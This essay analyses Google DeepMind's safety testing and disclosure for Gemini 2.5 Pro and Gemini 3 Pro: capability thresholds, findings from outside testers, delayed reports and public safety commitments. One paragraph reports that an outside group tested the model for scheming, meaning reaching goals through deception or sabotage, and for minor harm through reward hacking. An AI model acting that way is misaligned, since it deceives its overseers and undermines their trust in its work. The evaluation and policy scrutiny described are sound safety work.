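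That is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone. It is much weaker evidence about uplift because, as the Gemini Team had said of the older suite, a person might do the parts the model cannot and save a lot of time by using it for the rest.

In June, Google's tests indicated that no model was likely to reach the CBRN CCL before the next regular round of testing. But when it released Deep Think, the parallel-reasoning version of 2.5, on August 1, Google could not rule out that the model had reached it. Eight internal and seven outside experts had worked through attack scenarios. Their estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place varied, but they judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages. Google DeepMind launched Deep Think with added safeguards, including blocks on dangerous answers and human review of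 suspicious use. After further analysis, it decided that the model had not met the CCL.

The June inference still held, but with a smaller margin than you would expect from a threshold set "significantly below" the CCL. Google caught the problem because it also tests models outside the regular schedule when it sees an exceptional jump in ability.

In September 2025, Google changed the levels in version 3 of the FSF. The cyber uplift CCL no longer includes a tenfold cut in costs. A model now reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The CBRN level has similar wording and now covers attackers with medium as well as low resources. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro against the new cyber CCL, so the forecast about the original one was never properly tested.

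The rewording also helps explain why Gemini 3 Pro fell below a CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed, even though it did better on LAB-Bench and showed no significant change in virology. Google DeepMind describes the revised framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. Harm is what matters, but Google calls its estimates of harm from CBRN attacks "highly uncertain", and claims about expected harm are even harder for outsiders to check than claims about cost.

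Version 3 also added a CCL for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the first tests used 2.5 Pro as a comparison. In a study with 610 participants, conversations with 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behavior more than flashcards did on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and neither came near the alert threshold.

The next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, added tracked capability levels below the CCLs. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now places stealth and situational awareness at a tracked level, while AI research still has CCLs.

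## Outside testers, and whether the report answered its critics

Google staff designed, ran and graded the tests under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). People outside the company also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* summarizes their findings without giving scores or naming the testers.

### What the outside groups found

Google paid a small set of civil-society and commercial organizations with expertise in areas such as weapons, hacking and autonomous AI. It told each group to devise its own tests, so that the results would not just repeat Google's. Some groups attacked the model by hand and others automated the work. They had access to it for some weeks through AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Although they had more time and skill than most users, they had no deeper access to the model. Like AI Studio's other users, they could send requests, read replies and turn off the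 safety filters, but could not look inside the model.

Outside groups tested version 05-06. Google wanted early findings and did not have the groups test the final release, 06-17. No outside group had tested the Flash models, because Google reserves its external testing program for its most capable models and the largest jumps in ability.

For chemistry and biology, a team of scientists and logistics experts played attackers with a mission, a budget and a deadline. They got as much help as they could from the model to build a plan, which was then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model gave detailed and often accurate help in some scenarios, but the steps were too broad to enable a malicious actor. This is a harder test than Google's questions about separate steps, because the steps of a plan have to work together. The result is also reassuring because a novice would probably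 get less from the model than these experts did. Google's own chemistry tests were all multiple choice, so this exercise is the main evidence on how far the model could help with a chemical attack. Unfortunately, the published finding combines the two sciences, so readers can't tell how the model did on chemistry alone.

Another outside group tested the model on radiological and nuclear threats, asking single questions across the whole range and holding longer conversations on the riskiest topics. It found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on, and it did not measure uplift. Google's own experts had called some of the model's answers potentially actionable but did not say in which field, so it is unclear whether the two findings conflict.

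The cyber testers built imitation company networks with realistic flaws, misleading data and active defenses. They asked whether the model made attackers more capable and whether it let them do more in the same time. The second question matters because Google's own challenges did not measure time savings. But the published findings are only that 2.5 Pro was capable and showed a marked increase over Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is a low bar, since 1.5 Pro was a generation older and Google's tests had already put the new model over an early-warning threshold.

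One outside group tested for scheming by giving the model goals it could reach only through deception or sabotage. The model's ability to scheme was similar to that of the other models the group had evaluated, which Google does not name. The testers judged that the model could not cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed, though it might do minor harm through reward hacking (earning credit for a task without doing it as intended). These tests covered the model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability, while Google's own tests had left inclination out. Google did not publish how often the model schemed, which would therefore have been the most useful number.

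The Gemini Team describes outside tests on two other topics but gives no results. For indirect prompt injection, Google did publish its own figures. For radicalization and harm to democracy, it had no matching internal tests and says only that it passed the findings to the relevant teams.

After testing, the groups gave Google their reports, along with the prompts and replies. Google's specialists then rated the severity of the outputs under the company's own policies and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level (CCL). Companies normally sort findings this way, but the public has only Google's paraphrase of work by people it paid, and nobody can ask the groups whether the paraphrase is fair because they are unnamed.

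### From release to report

The outside findings reached the public almost three months after the model did.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | The model, with no safety document |
| April 16 | 22 | A short model card, without FSF results |
| April 28 | 34 | A 17-page version of the card, with FSF results |
| May 9 | 45 | A further update covering version 05-06 |
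| June 17 | 84 | The technical report, with the outside findings |

The last row uses the date on the technical report. Nolan (2025) writes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the report appeared in late June.

Criticism began within days of the release. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". It argued that voluntary regulation depends on disclosure, and that without a model card nobody outside Google could know whether the company had tested the model at all. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their own models might soon help people build biological weapons.

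Google answered that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said on April 3 that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the production launch. By Google's account, an experimental release is meant to put a model out in a limited way and learn from users. But as TIME reported, Google had given this model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, so the release hardly seems limited.

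### The criticisms one by one

Complaints continued after the April 16 card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) sets out the objections: the card was late, it had no red-teaming results, and Google meant to publish only one full report per model family. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also found the card too sparse.

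No later document could change the fact that Google published late. Bankston suspected something worse, that Google had released the model before it finished testing. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had come before release, a list that leaves out the FSF tests. In the April 16 card, Google wrote that it had run its evaluations, including the FSF tests, "prior to release". Google dropped that phrase from the May revision and wrote instead that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

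That may be just an edit. But Google has not said when it ran its FSF tests, and if it had complete results for 2.5 on release day, it would have had little need to rely on those for 2.0. If the tests finished after the release, the public was already using the model when Google learned that it had passed a cyber alert threshold. Bankston's suspicion is unproven, but the technical report doesn't rule it out.

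Gülen reports that the experts faulted the card for not mentioning the FSF. A copy dated April 16 does mention it, in a list of the kinds of evaluation Google carried out, and in the same copy Google promised that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Unless Google added the line later without changing the date, the press claim was wrong as stated. The more important omission was the FSF results, which Google supplied twelve days later, in the April 28 update. The technical report mostly brought newer FSF numbers, though it often gets the credit for disclosing the results. For example, the number of hard cyber challenges solved rose from 4 to 6 out of 12.

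The technical report partly answered Bankston's request for red-team results. It added the outside groups' findings and failure rates from automated red teaming, but no rates from human attackers. His example was an attempt to trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon. On that, the report gave qualitative opinions from experts inside and outside the company.

The June report covered outside testing much better than the updated card, which had mentioned "third party external testers" without giving their findings. The report has several pages about them. But those findings concern version 05-06, which came out six weeks after the first public release, so they cannot show that any outsider tested the model before that release. Some groups may have started before 05-06 came out, since the card already mentioned outside testers in April. The Gemini Team writes that its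 general process for much-improved models includes testing by "a government body", but does not name the body or say that this body tested 2.5 Pro. The section on outside testing mentions only civil-society and commercial groups.

Google kept its policy of one technical report per model family. Bankston feared that specialized versions of a model, tuned for coding or cybersecurity, might behave quite differently from the original and get no published tests. The June report contains no commitment to publish such tests. Google did later publish a model card with separate FSF results for Deep Think, the stronger version of 2.5 Pro, so in that case the policy did less damage than he feared.

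There is also some case for waiting, because the first safety figures would not have been very reliable even if Google had published them promptly on March 25. By May, Google had recalculated the figures in the April 16 card with new tests. For the same model, the gain in instruction following over 1.5 Pro shrank from 12.6% to 4.3%, and the drop in violations on image inputs shrank from 4.2% to 0.8%. The drop on text grew from 3.6% to 7.0%.

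### What Google had promised

The critics were holding Google to its own pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all significant new models more powerful than the current frontier. The reports were to include safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. Google advertised 2.5 Pro as state of the art, so it was hard to argue that the White House pledge didn't cover it. In October 2023, Google also accepted a G7 code of conduct with similar language.

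The dispute came to center on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates them to May 21, 2024, not February as TIME and Nolan have it. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy. Three of its paragraphs bear on Gemini 2.5:

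- Paragraph I commits companies to assess risks before deployment, and says they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII commits them to public transparency about how they do this, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

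On August 29, 2025, 157 days after the release, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The letter now lists 63 names, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

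The letter is a little unfair to Google. It describes a "minimal" card appearing a month after release, but by then the card had grown to 17 pages and included FSF results. It also omits the technical report, which had been public for about two months. PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, acknowledges the later reports and makes a narrower case. It accuses Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I by reporting late and saying nothing about outside tests, and the wording of paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

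Google denied breaking any commitment and said its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Google then told TIME that the outside experts included the AI security company Dreadnode, Vaultis, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for scheming. It had not named them publicly in the previous five months. UK AISI had also tested the model, but Google shared it with the institute only after the March 25 release.

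The delay did not clearly breach the pledges, which set no deadline for publication. Read literally, they allow a company to report after three months. A same-day rule might also push testers to hurry, and the recalculated figures suggest that this is a real drawback. Some rivals were no faster. xAI released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it in late August, and OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said his group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

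This defense is reasonably convincing on timing, although most people would expect a promised safety report to arrive with the product. UK AISI's late access is also less clearly a breach than it seems. The words "as appropriate" give companies a lot of discretion, and the text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Still, testing after release cannot inform the decision to release, and the institute had received earlier generations of Gemini for evaluation.

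Paragraph VIII is not qualified by "as appropriate", and Google could have met it with one sentence in April. Nolan and Kahn had asked directly whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google's reply did not address the question. Even if the delay was excusable, Google did not fully comply until August at the earliest, when it answered the question about the British institute in a statement to TIME but did not mention the American one.

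### What changed afterward

Google reported faster on the next generation. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in November 2025, the same month as the model, with a note that it held more essential information than earlier cards. A separate Frontier Safety Framework report from Google DeepMind is dated the same month. The equivalent results for Gemini 2.5 Pro took 34 days.

Google DeepMind was slower to name its outside testers. A complaint on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, was that the Gemini 3 documents still did not identify them, though the testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3, in an announcement about its partnership with UK AISI. An announcement is better than an answer to a journalist, but readers can't tell from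 this one who tested what, or when.

The level of detail in Google's reports has both risen and fallen. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the FSF results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. This is defensible if Flash is less capable in every risk area. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was stronger than its predecessor and had its own FSF tests, but *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for publishing only a quick summary of them.

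The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C− in its July 2025 index of company safety practices, a month after the technical report was published. Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI a C. The index covers much more than disclosure, so the grade is only weak evidence about the report.

A California law now covers part of what the pledges left vague. SB 53 had just cleared a committee when Transformer called for regulation in March 2025, and the state enacted it that September. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they need not name the evaluators. A 22-day wait would break the rule on timing. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and Google might have claimed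 that exemption for its "experimental" release, but the claim would have been weak for a model offered to hundreds of millions of users.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, also sets a deadline, but mainly for reporting to regulators. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their riskiest models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.
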